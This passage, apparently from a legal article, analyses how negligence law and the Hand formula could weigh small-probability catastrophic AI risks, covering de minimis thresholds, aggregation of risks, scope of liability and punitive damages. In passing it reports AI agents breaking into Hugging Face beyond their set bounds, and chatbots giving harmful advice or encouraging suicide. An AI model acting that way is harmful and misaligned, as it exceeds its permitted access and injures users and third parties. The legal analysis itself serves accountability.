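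The Privy Council reversed that part of his decision. In *Overseas Tankship*, Lord Reid reasoned that a reasonable man neglects a real risk, even a small one, only if he has a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of eliminating it. He needs no such reason to disregard "a mere possibility which would never influence the mind of a reasonable man." Letting the oil escape was an offence and wasted the oil, so the engineers had no valid reason to neglect the risk, and the burden of the precaution in Hand's terms was less than zero.

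Wright (2008), in *The refreshing SCC*, a message to an online group of private-law scholars, reads the two cases as recognizing three levels of risk:

- A far-fetched risk does not count as foreseeable, and nobody has to guard against it.
- A real but insignificant risk usually need not be avoided, but ignoring it may be negligent if the defendant had no valid reason to do so.
- A substantial risk is negligent whatever it would cost to avoid, unless, Wright would add, it is justified by benefits to the people it endangers.

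American law has something like the middle level. In *Adams v. Bullock* (1919), a boy on a bridge swung a long wire against a trolley company's overhead line and got a shock. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York excused the company, but he wrote that "chance of harm, though remote, may betoken negligence, if needless." American courts more often handle remote risks through foreseeability, which is less precise. It can exclude dangers that nobody could have imagined, but a pandemic designed with a model's help is plainly foreseeable whether its chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

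The English rule would work well for cheap precautions. A developer that skipped a $10 million safety regime would need a reason beyond its belief that a disaster was unlikely. The rule is less help with expensive precautions. Lord Reid accepted considerable expense as a valid reason for skipping a precaution but did not explain how much expense a very grave danger would warrant, so a court would have to go back to weighing B against P and L.

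### One in a million

American regulators have been more willing to use a number, and many treat an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as negligible, or de minimis. That threshold is a convention. For drug residues in meat, the Food and Drug Administration proposed 1 in 100 million in 1973 and settled on one in a million in 1977. The EPA also starts from one in a million when deciding how thoroughly to clean up contaminated land, but it accepts risks of up to 1 in 10,000.

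The Supreme Court came close to endorsing a threshold in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Benzene case. It set aside an Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule that cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, read the statute to require a finding that the existing limit left a "significant" risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water could not be significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapors might well be. He declined to fix a number between them, and he allowed the agency to lean toward overprotection when it interpreted uncertain data.

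Congress can bar agencies from setting a threshold below which they ignore a risk. The Delaney clause, a 1958 law, banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. EPA still allowed residues of four pesticides in processed food because it considered the cancer risk negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the clause allowed no such exception, however small the risk. Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause four years later.

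Neither case binds a court deciding a negligence claim, and the principle behind regulatory exceptions fits catastrophes poorly. In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), another federal appeals court said that agencies may overlook trivial matters when regulating them would yield a gain of "trivial or no value." That test concerns the benefit of acting, which can be large for a catastrophe even when its probability is minute. A precaution that lowered the chance of extinction by one in two million would prevent about $58 billion in expected harm at the official value per life. Under a one-in-a-million threshold, a developer could skip that precaution even if it cost only $150 million.

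The convention also arose for harms that strike people separately. If a pesticide gives each of 340 million Americans a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of cancer, about 340 of them will get it over several decades. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all of them has the same expected number of victims and exposes each person to the same risk, but it threatens the whole country at once. A regulator who accepts the first risk has not decided to accept the second. American negligence law has not adopted the convention, and in *Helling v. Carey* a court required a precaution against a risk of about 1 in 25,000.

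### Whether it is rational to ignore a small chance

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), Beckstead and Thomas trace the idea of treating small probabilities as zero to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Recent defenders of the idea include the philosophers Nicholas Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), and Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) responds to both.

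Smith argues that people have limited time and can calculate only so precisely, so any reasonable decision rule must allow a margin of error. Everyone agrees that a person may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. With a margin of error, a person may also ignore outcomes whose probability is below some small amount. Wilkinson replies that this new rule needs a margin of error as well. If people may ignore anything below one in a billion, they may ignore anything below two in a billion, then three, and eventually everything. He adds that Smith prefers a version in which the threshold can vary with the decision, and that this version does not rule out fanaticism.

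Wilkinson's reply works well against Smith, but it would matter little to a legislature, because a legal threshold needs to give acceptable results more than it needs a deep justification. Laws routinely draw arbitrary lines, and a speed limit of 55 does not become 56 because drivers' speedometers are imprecise.

Monton argues that averages are a good guide over many repetitions, but a person lives only once, and nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-trillion bet. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for choices about one's own life. For moral choices, he points out that very many people make decisions, so a policy of maximizing expected value should work out well across all of them. This long-run defense of averages has the same weakness for catastrophes as before. If developers made 300 separate decisions to take precautions, each removing a one-in-a-million risk, the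 chance that any of them would prevent a catastrophe would be about 1 in 3,300.

A better answer to Monton is that people pay to reduce small risks to themselves even though they live only once. Estimates of the value of a statistical life rely on such payments, although the payments concern risks far larger than one in a trillion. Negligence law also judges risks that a defendant imposes on other people, who have not agreed to treat their own small risk of death as zero.

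In the positive argument, Wilkinson asks whether a slightly smaller chance of a vastly larger benefit is worth taking. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar argument with a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999 squared, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

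Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such choices must have one of three unpalatable features. It may be reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical, and approve the whole series of swaps. It may be timid, and reject some swap no matter how much larger the next prize is. Or it may deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They make a parallel argument for bad outcomes and think the case against timidity is, if anything, stronger there.

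A legal threshold of one in a million is a timid rule. In a negligence case, a precaution that removed a 1.01-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths would count in full, at about $143 million, but one that removed a 0.99-in-a-million chance of everyone's death would count for nothing, despite an expected value of about $115 billion.

Many people would still rather accept that oddity than fanaticism. Wilkinson concedes that someone might reject the swaps and see little problem in doing so, and he relies on further arguments to show that the problem isn't small. He also warns against trusting intuition about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, mock jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. Tarsney, in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, defends a middle position on which a person may reasonably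 have no fixed preference between the safe choice and the long shot. If he is right, a developer could reasonably take or skip a precaution against a sufficiently remote catastrophe. Skipping it would then not be negligent, because a defendant who makes one of several reasonable choices has not breached its duty.

### The same risk in different units

The most serious practical objection to a threshold is that its result depends on how someone describes the risk. Suppose a developer's model holds a billion conversations a day, and each has a one in 100 trillion (10^-14) chance of setting off a catastrophe.

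| Period | Chance of catastrophe | Under a one-in-a-million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 in 100 trillion | Ignored |
| One day | 1 in 100,000 | Counted |
| One year | About 0.4% | Counted |
| Ten years | About 3.6% | Counted |

The developer's lawyer would state the risk per conversation and the plaintiff's lawyer per year, and both figures would be arithmetically correct.

Even eminent people have dismissed small risks without accounting for repeated exposure. In 1777, the naturalist Buffon proposed that people should ignore any chance below 1 in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Over a year, that daily chance adds up to about 3.6%. Justice Stevens's example of an insignificant risk was a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer per drink of water, while his example of a significant risk referred to regular exposure.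 If all 340 million Americans drank eight glasses a day at the one-in-a-billion risk, about 1,000 of them would get a fatal cancer every year.

Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson turn this into a general dilemma in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020). If people apply a threshold to each risk separately, they may ignore a set of risks that together make someone's death certain. If they first add up all the relevant risks, they need information that ordinary decision-makers lack.

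This problem mostly doesn't affect the Hand formula because the unit cancels out. Suppose a safeguard costs $150 million a year and would remove the whole risk of a catastrophe that kills ten million people. It costs about 0.04 cents per conversation and prevents $1.42 of expected harm per conversation. Over a year, it prevents about $518 billion of expected harm. Either way, the benefit is roughly 3,500 times the cost. A court only has to measure B and P over the same period and set of conversations, which the untaken precaution usually determines. A safeguard built into a model, for example, covers every conversation the model has while the safeguard is in place.

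English judges already consider such counts. In *Lewis*, the trial judge remarked that the number of cricket games played in the park did not really matter, and the High Court treated that as an error. The park's pitches had between 225 and 317 bookings a year, the park had at least 10 million visits, and an official who had worked for the council since 1989 knew of no similar injury. The High Court concluded from this evidence that the chance of an accident was remote.

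The yearly figure of 0.4%, however, assumes that each conversation carries an independent chance of disaster. Suppose instead that the model has a one in 10 billion chance of containing a hidden flaw, and that if the flaw exists, each conversation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a catastrophe. The chance in the first conversation is still one in 100 trillion. But if the flaw exists, it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe within a day, and if it doesn't exist, no number of conversations will cause harm. The yearly risk is therefore only one in 10 billion. An expert who multiplies a per-conversation figure by a billion should have to explain why the risks are independent.

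Lawyers could also divide a risk by scenario instead of by time. A 1% chance of an engineered pandemic becomes a million chances of one in 100 million each if a witness specifies the pathogen, city and month precisely enough. Beckstead and Thomas make the same criticism of ignoring unlikely outcomes one by one, and describe a repair they call tail discounting. Tail discounting uses the chance of an outcome *at least as bad* as a given one, which groups the million scenarios back together. They think the repaired rule is still implausibly timid. It also doesn't stop lawyers from dividing the risk by conversation.

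### Developers just under the line

A statute could specify the unit of risk by treating any risk below one in a million per developer per year as negligible. Suppose 200 developers each run a 0.9-in-a-million yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills ten million people. Their combined risk is about 1 in 5,600 a year, though each developer is below the threshold. If each could remove its share of the risk for $50 million, each would prevent about $128 million of expected harm. The Hand formula would require all 200 to do so. Under the threshold, none would have to, which would save them $10 billion and leave the public with $25.6 billion of expected harm.

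A developer just above the threshold might also split a service among several subsidiaries so that each falls below it, or buy only enough safety to reach 0.99 in a million, even if the next improvement was very cheap. If the threshold applies to the risk reduction from each precaution, a single developer could skip twenty safeguards that each remove 0.9 in a million and leave in place a risk of 18 in a million.

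Applying the threshold to the whole industry would fix the arithmetic but raise the other half of Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma. No developer knows what its rivals' models might do, so none could tell whether the industry was above the threshold.

### Limiting the loss instead

If a threshold is the wrong way to block the fanatical conclusion, a court could cap L instead. The philosophical version is the claim that value is bounded, so that beyond some point extra lives add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, strangely, how much it matters to help people here could then depend on how many good lives there have been in distant galaxies, because those lives might already have brought the total close to the limit.

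A court would face a version of this problem if it capped L at a sum of money. With a cap of $1 trillion, equivalent to about 70,000 deaths, a safeguard that cut the likely toll of a pandemic from ten million people to 100,000 would have no value under the formula, since both figures exceed the cap.

A court can avoid this by counting everyone alive and nobody else. It gives each of them full weight, and the size of the population sets the ceiling. This approach leaves out future generations, as Shulman and Thornley also do, though many philosophers would regard those generations as most of what extinction destroys.

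This ceiling in effect sets a probability threshold that is lower for less expensive precautions. A $10 million precaution is excluded only if it lowers the chance of extinction by less than about 1 in 12 billion. Lawyers cannot change the result by redescribing the risk. But a witness who puts the probability at one in a million instead of one in a trillion can still justify $116 billion of precautions, so the court would still need some way to question the probability.

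### Asking what supports the number

Pascal's first response to the mugger was sensible. He thought there might be one chance in a thousand of getting back ten times the money, but he rated his chance of getting 20,000 livres "much lower." Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notices that the mugger does not object to this reasoning. Pascal's error was to agree to a single probability for every promise. If he had kept lowering the probability at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise would have been large enough to persuade him.

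According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a general rule of this kind. His "leverage penalty" lowers the probability of a claim in proportion to how many people it says one person's choice will affect, because very few people can have that much influence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who named Pascal's mugging, objected that the penalty could lead people to dismiss claims that are probable enough to take seriously. The objection has some force for AI, because a handful of companies do control the most capable models. A court can establish this from ordinary evidence, without assuming that unusual influence is impossible.

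A court could instead adjust each estimate for its reliability. *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposes treating an estimate as a noisy measurement and moving it toward the results of similar cases. In the standard version, the estimate gets a weight of s² / (s² + e²), where s is the spread among similar cases and e is the likely error in the estimate.

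Suppose comparable precautions have usually reduced the risk of catastrophe by about one in a billion, give or take a factor of ten. An expert claims that a new precaution would reduce it by one in a thousand, using a method that could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Measured in powers of ten, s is 1 and e is 3, so the expert's figure gets a weight of one tenth. The central estimate rises only to about 1 in 250 million. The Hand formula uses the average, which is about 1 in 23 million because the remaining uncertainty includes some much larger values. For a catastrophe that would kill ten million people, the adjustment lowers the value of the precaution from $142 billion to about $6 million.

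The example also shows the method's weakness. Nobody has a record of how much past precautions reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the one-in-a-billion starting point is itself a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. When the harm is extinction, the adjusted estimate is still worth about $5 billion. Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) explores a related idea. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his expected value calculations, and the two consider how far this would help him avoid future muggings.

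For the courtroom mugging, a simpler objection may be enough. The P in the Hand formula is a *net* reduction in risk, and a precaution can also raise the risk. The developer could call an expert to testify that the extra test would have delayed its release, let a less careful rival take the lead, and raised the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Critics of Pascal's wager similarly argued that other possible gods might punish the bet. At probabilities this small, nobody can tell whether the test would reduce the risk overall.

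This objection does not apply to every small number. Tests of a jailbreak filter, for example, can show that it probably reduces a risk even if experts' estimates of that risk differ by a factor of a thousand. Engineers and astronomers also have good evidence for some very small probabilities, such as the chance of a large asteroid impact in a given year. The plaintiff should have to show how the untaken precaution would have made a catastrophe less likely, and why that effect would probably outweigh any danger it added. The expert in the courtroom mugging cannot show this, so her claim would fail even if courts set no minimum probability.

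## Whether catastrophic risks that never occurred count in an ordinary injury suit

Suppose an AI model gives a user dangerous medical advice, she follows it, and she sues the developer over her injuries. Her lawyer argues that the developer should have spent another $50 million on safety tests before releasing the model. The tests would have prevented $20 million of expected harm to users like her. They would also have lowered the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, preventing another $100 million of expected harm. If the court counts only the injuries to users, she loses because the tests cost more than the harm they would have prevented. If it also counts the catastrophe, the developer was negligent because the tests would have prevented $120 million of expected harm for $50 million.

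The catastrophe in this example is an unrealized risk that the developer created but that had nothing to do with the user's injury. Courts will seldom consider the worst AI risks except as unrealized ones. Once the $20 million for users is counted, the break-even probability for the catastrophe is only 0.015%.

### Which risks a court adds together

The wording of section 3 of the Restatement (Third) favors counting every foreseeable harm, including those that never occurred. One of its factors, as reprinted by Open Casebook, is the foreseeable severity of "any harm that may ensue." Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, quotes an official comment under which courts compare the burden of precautions with "the overall level of the foreseeable risk created by the actor's conduct." Economists of accident law take the same approach. Grady, in *Causation and Foreseeability*, draws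 the benefit of care as a curve that includes several expected harms, all of which more care would reduce.

In *Misalignments in Tort Law*, Porat (2011) describes a factory with 100 employees, five of them disabled, and no railings on its stairs. Railings would cost 80 and would reduce expected harm by 30 for the able-bodied employees and by 60 for the disabled ones. Neither reduction alone justifies the cost, but the combined reduction of 90 does. Porat argues that courts do add such risks together, and should, unless there is a special policy reason not to.

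The narrower reading starts from the idea that negligence is a wrong to a particular person. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helping a passenger onto a train knocked a package from his arms. It held fireworks, which exploded and toppled some scales onto a woman farther down the platform. Judge Cardozo held that she could not base a claim on the guards' carelessness toward somebody else. By the same logic, a developer might argue that an injured user cannot enforce the developer's duty to the victims of a future pandemic.

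But she is in a better position than Palsgraf. The guards could not have foreseen any danger to a woman so far away, while bad medical advice is an obvious danger to the person who asks for it. Courts also have to add up risks to strangers in ordinary cases. In Porat's example, a factory with 100 able-bodied employees may go without railings, but one with 500 may not. Nobody would argue that only the 400 extra workers could sue after a fall.

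That example involves one kind of accident, but the user wants to combine two. The broader reading still has more support. Green and Gilead (2012) reject most of Porat's argument in *Maligned Misalignments* but agree that courts should consider all foreseeable risks when deciding whether conduct was negligent.

Some parts of a catastrophe might still not count. Geistfeld points out that the duty of care determines which risks enter the calculation, and courts mostly recognize no duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm. Porat thinks that at least some of those harms do and should count toward breach. The disagreement could decide the user's case. If $75 million of the $100 million came from businesses that lost money without physical damage, Geistfeld's approach would leave $25 million of catastrophic harm and $20 million of harm to users. That total of $45 million is less than the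 $50 million cost of the tests, so the developer could lawfully skip them.

A court that considers unrealized dangers would also have to consider unrealized benefits. Porat notes that courts already consider the risks that a defendant's conduct reduces. Ramakrishnan suggests that releasing a model with strong hacking abilities might sometimes help defenders more than attackers. The developer could therefore respond to arguments about catastrophic risk with evidence that its model, or the speed of its release, made some other catastrophe less likely.

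### The loaded gun and the broken toe

The user could prove breach by pointing to catastrophic risks but lose the case because the injury did not result from those risks. The scope-of-liability rule in Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) limits liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious." Steenson (2023) explains that the harm has to be of the same general type as the harms that made the conduct tortious.

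The Restatement gives the example of a hunter who hands a loaded gun to a child. She drops the gun on her toe, and the toe breaks. The hunter was negligent only because the child might have shot someone. The gun was not especially heavy or awkward to hold, so he does not have to pay for the broken toe.

The developer's lawyer will argue that bad medical advice, like the broken toe, is outside the risk that made the conduct negligent. The user has just persuaded the court that the tests were worth $50 million only because they reduced the risk of catastrophe, so that risk must be what made skipping them negligent. If she leaves it out to avoid this reply, the tests cost more than they save, and skipping them was not negligent under the Hand formula.

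How convincing the reply is depends on the numbers.

| Expected catastrophic harm the tests would prevent | Total, with $20 million for users | Careless to skip the tests? | Would the catastrophe alone justify them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $40 million | No | No |
| $40 million | $60 million | Yes | No |
| $100 million | $120 million | Yes | Yes |

At $40 million, the case looks like Porat's railings. Neither danger alone would justify the tests, so the risk to users is clearly among the risks that made the developer negligent. At $100 million, the developer can argue that it would have been just as negligent if no user had been in danger. A strict reading of Section 29 would therefore give the user a good claim against a moderately dangerous developer but a poor one against a very dangerous developer.

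Porat would avoid this result by making negligent defendants pay for every foreseeable harm their carelessness caused. He regards the danger to the child's toe as part of the "cluster of risks" that made the hunter negligent, even if it was too small to matter alone. He suspects that judges and jurors focus on the unusual risk and forget the ordinary ones that also counted toward negligence. An engineered pandemic would easily distract them from bad medical advice. Green and Gilead disagree. They would count every risk at the breach stage but make the defendant pay only for harm from the unreasonable ones, which they think gives better incentives and fairer results. On their view, the user would probably recover nothing, because it would have been reasonable to run a $20 million risk to save $50 million.

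Fennell (2022), in *The Gun and the Paperweight*, offers a more precise test. She would impose liability whenever reducing the risk that led to the injury helps to justify the precaution, even if that risk is too small to justify it alone. In her example, an accountant uses a loaded gun as a paperweight and it falls on a client's foot. Putting the gun in a drawer would have prevented both shootings and crushed toes. But people are allowed to keep heavy objects on their desks, which suggests that the convenience of a paperweight outweighs the risk to toes. Preventing crushed toes therefore adds nothing to the case for putting the gun away, and the accountant should not have to pay for the client's injury.

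Under this test, the user should usually win. Safety tests that look for help with weapons can also look for bad medical advice at little extra cost, so the $50 million also buys real protection for users. The result would change if the untaken precaution were removing most chemistry from the model's training data. That might stop a would-be poisoner, and it might also have kept a user from hurting himself with a homemade cleaning product. But it would deprive everyone else of useful answers, and if those answers are worth more than preventing such accidents, his injury is like the broken toe.

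Fennell's approach seems the best of the four for AI, because safety measures for general-purpose models nearly always address many dangers at once. But it requires a court to work out the separate costs of reducing each risk, which is difficult even for something as simple as a paperweight, so she recommends using broad categories.

The Restatement leaves open how broadly to define the danger. If the danger is "a model that gives out harmful information," it covers both the pandemic and the medical advice. If it is "mass death from an engineered pathogen," it covers only the pandemic. The older Restatement (Second) may be more favorable to the user. Porat quotes the newer version's reporter, the scholar who drafted it, as acknowledging that liability for all the risks of a person's conduct is consistent with the older one.

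### Choosing a smaller precaution

The plaintiff can often avoid the problem by choosing a different precaution. Mark Grady argued in *Untaken Precautions* (1989) that the plaintiff's choice of untaken precaution defines the analysis for everyone else, including the defendant and any appellate court. The user could drop the $50 million tests and argue for a $5 million filter on medical questions that would have prevented $15 million of injuries. She would then win on the ordinary risk alone, and section 29 would be no obstacle.

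Like Grady, Fennell notes a tension in this strategy. A smaller failing is more likely to have been worth correcting but less likely to have caused the accident. If the filter would have missed the advice that hurt the user, she has to base her claim on the failure to run the expensive tests.

The plaintiff must also show that the tests would have found the fault in the model, not just that they would have delayed its release until after the day she asked her question. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a speeding trolley car as it passed. The speeding put the car under the tree at that moment, but another speed might have put it there at another moment, so courts do not treat such an accident as a result of the speeding.

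### The chatbot deaths and the Hugging Face intrusion

The plaintiffs now suing AI developers for negligence have little need to argue about catastrophic risks. Besides *Garcia*, which the parties settled, Ramakrishnan lists *Raine* and *Shamblin*, filed against OpenAI in California state courts in August and November 2025, and *Montoya*, filed against Character Technologies in federal court in Colorado in September 2025. The Raine family's allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week seems to be the closest parallel in these suits to the user's $50 million tests, because months of delay could cost a great deal and the evaluation could have covered dangers much larger than one death.

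The families would do better to argue for a narrower precaution, such as safeguards that look for strong signs of distress in a user's messages. Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now have these safeguards, which is good evidence that they are affordable. A family could count the risk to every other user who talks to the model about suicide, including those who came to no harm, because those unrealized risks are of the same kind as the harm in the suit. With enough users, the total risk would outweigh the cost of the safeguards.

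Ramakrishnan would also let some plaintiffs skip the calculation. He proposes a "malfunction" rule, borrowed from products liability, for models that behave in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or that clearly perform less safely than people are entitled to expect. If a model encouraged a user to kill himself, the case could go to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless.

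In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose Hugging Face sued for the cost of repairing its systems and argued that OpenAI should have confined the agents more securely. Secure confinement is valuable largely because agents outside their operator's control might do something far worse. But in this intrusion, too, agents did damage outside the bounds set for them. A court could count the catastrophic risk toward breach and still find that the actual harm was of the same general type as that risk, so the loaded-gun example would not help OpenAI.

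Hugging Face would have more trouble establishing a duty of care, because much of its loss would be financial. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend that duty to economic injuries when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer, and breaking into a company's computers seems to qualify. Courts have not yet adopted either of his proposals as a general rule for AI.

### Talk of extinction in front of a jury

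Even if catastrophic risk counts, a judge may limit what jurors hear about it. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. California has a similar rule.

In 2026, a federal judge in Oakland limited testimony about catastrophic AI risks in Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI moved to block testimony from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, according to Local News Matters. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios. She warned them not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, according to ABC News, and cut off an exchange about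 whether AI could kill everyone, according to TechRadar. The outcome did not depend on those dangers, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge accepted its advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The ruling is weak guidance for a negligence suit because whether AI might cause extinction had almost no bearing on whether OpenAI's leaders broke their promises to Musk. In the user's case, whether the developer was careless depends on the size of the catastrophic risk, and excluding evidence of that risk would guarantee that she lost. A judge would have trouble calling that evidence marginal. It could still prejudice a jury, since a juror frightened by the prospect of human extinction might punish the developer for building AI at all.

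A judge could let an expert testify about how much the tests would have lowered the risk and how many deaths were at stake, but exclude vivid scenarios. The judge could also instruct jurors to use that testimony only to decide whether the tests were worth their cost. Whether the evidence is admitted should also depend on which precaution the plaintiff says the defendant should have taken. If a family argues for a cheap safeguard against suicide, evidence about engineered pandemics is irrelevant to its claim, and a judge should exclude it.

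### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Even if a court counted the catastrophe, the developer would have little reason to run the tests. If it skips them and loses every suit, it can expect to pay users $20 million. With $5 billion in assets, as in Ramakrishnan's example, it can expect to lose another $2.5 million to the catastrophe. The total is less than half the cost of the tests. Similarly, if only disabled employees can sue, Porat's employer would rather pay them 60 than spend 80 on railings.

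Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. In the smaller cases that do reach a court, developers would in effect pay in advance for disasters that could not be compensated afterward.

In the example, nearly all of the $100 million of expected catastrophic harm is beyond what the developer could pay. Spread over the $20 million of expected injuries to users, that uncollectible harm comes to about $5 in punitive damages for each $1 of compensation. A user with $400,000 in injuries would receive about $2 million more. The developer's expected liability for skipping the tests would rise to roughly $120 million, so it would run them. A smaller award would be enough if courts judged breach accurately because, as Porat points out, a defendant will take a precaution if its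 expected liability for not doing so is any higher than the precaution's cost. Here, $1.50 in punitive damages for each $1 of compensation would be enough, raising the developer's expected liability to $52.5 million.

In most cases, current law does not allow punitive damages for catastrophic risks that never occurred, because such damages generally require malice or recklessness. Courts could already award them against a developer that skipped the tests because lawsuits would be cheaper. Geistfeld argues that a defendant has no right to pay compensation instead of taking reasonable care, and that one who tries to is open to punitive damages. But courts could not award them against a developer that honestly underestimated the danger, and Weil would drop the requirement of malice or recklessness.

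The user would still have to win her ordinary claim first, which would again mean proving breach. Weil considers strict liability for advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would remove the need to prove breach. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would accept it. Courts have generally refused to apply strict liability of this kind to people who sell dangerous things to others, and the Restatement (Third) excludes activities in common use, as powerful AI may soon be.

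Punitive damages could also lead developers to prevent small accidents instead of large ones. Suppose a $30 million filter would stop the bad advice but do nothing about the catastrophe. With ordinary damages, the developer would not buy the filter, because it would save only $20 million in liability. With punitive damages, the filter would save about $120 million and cost $20 million less than the tests, so the developer would buy it instead. The injuries would stop, but $100 million of expected catastrophic harm would remain, without the small accidents that might have warned the public about it.

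Weil would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. With the filter available, the award would be zero. The developer would not waste $30 million on the filter, but it would have no reason to run the tests either. The proposal therefore works best when the same fix prevents both kinds of harm, as better confinement might for runaway agents. It does little about a catastrophe that small accidents are unlikely to precede, because the developer would not expect to pay punitive damages.

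### Constitutional limits on the award

The Supreme Court has also limited punitive damages under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and a legislature cannot remove those limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court overturned a $145 million punitive award to a couple who had received $1 million in compensation. It said few awards more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable, though it left room for larger ones where especially bad conduct caused little economic loss.

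The five-to-one award in the user's case would be within that limit. But if the tests would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.05, the expected catastrophic harm would be $1 billion and the ratio would be 50 to 1. The limit therefore cuts awards most for the most dangerous developers.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be a greater obstacle. An Oregon jury awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Jurors may consider the danger to others only when judging how reprehensible the conduct was.

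Weil's defenders could reply that the award doesn't punish injury to strangers, because an unrealized catastrophe has injured nobody, but that may not be enough. The Court worried that a defendant cannot answer claims about people who are not in court and that jurors would have to speculate about them. Both worries apply even more strongly to people who might have died in a disaster that never happened. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris* it explained that the potential harm in such cases was harm to the plaintiff. If the $100 million of expected catastrophic harm were spread evenly over everyone alive, the user's share would be a little over one cent.

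A legislature could avoid these limits by requiring developers to pay a fee or carry insurance for the risk, whether or not a particular user had been hurt.

### Liability bills in 2026

Neither the California and New York laws on frontier models nor the duty of care in the Senate draft would settle which risks a court should count. A more ambitious proposal is Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill that the advocacy group published in July for legislators to adopt. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines as any of these:

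- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

The model bill would let victims sue without proving carelessness, and every frontier developer in the chain that produced the model would be liable for the whole loss. Existing negligence claims would remain available. The bill would not change the position of the user who received bad medical advice, because her injury is not catastrophic and the catastrophe has not happened.

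It might do more for the families in the chatbot suits. The thresholds apply to any 12-month period as well as to single events, so 100 separate deaths in a year could count as catastrophic harm. The families would then not have to prove breach or argue about which risks a developer should have considered.

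## Giving extra weight to severe harm

After deciding which risks to count, a court must still decide how much weight to give them. The Hand formula gives a dollar of expected harm the same weight as a dollar spent on safety, whether the harm is a burned field or a pandemic. Some legal rules favor safety by, in effect, applying a disproportion multiplier, a number k greater than 1, to the expected harm. A defendant must then take a precaution unless its burden exceeds k times P times L.

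The multiplier lowers the break-even probability. The last safety step in Ramakrishnan's example costs $150 million and guards against a $200 billion catastrophe, which gives these figures:

| Multiplier (k) | Break-even risk reduction | As odds, roughly | Most a developer must spend to remove 0.05 percentage points of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075% | 1 in 1,300 | $100 million |
| 3 | 0.025% | 1 in 4,000 | $300 million |
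| 10 | 0.0075% | 1 in 13,000 | $1 billion |

A multiplier of k changes the result only for precautions that cost between one and k times the expected harm they prevent. In the original example, the step removes 0.4 points of risk, so the developer must take it with or without a multiplier. If it removed only 0.05 points, the developer could skip it under the plain formula but would have to take it under a multiplier of 3. The range of cases a multiplier affects is small compared with the disagreement about P. Five experts testified about the step, and their highest estimate was 100,000 times their lowest. A court that accepted the lowest would need a multiplier of 750 to require the step.

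### Edwards and gross disproportion

The best-known multiplier comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed. A statute required mine owners to make such roads secure unless they could show that this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in its mines, but the English Court of Appeal rejected the defense. Lord Justice Asquith said that the risk must be weighed against the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a gross disproportion between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

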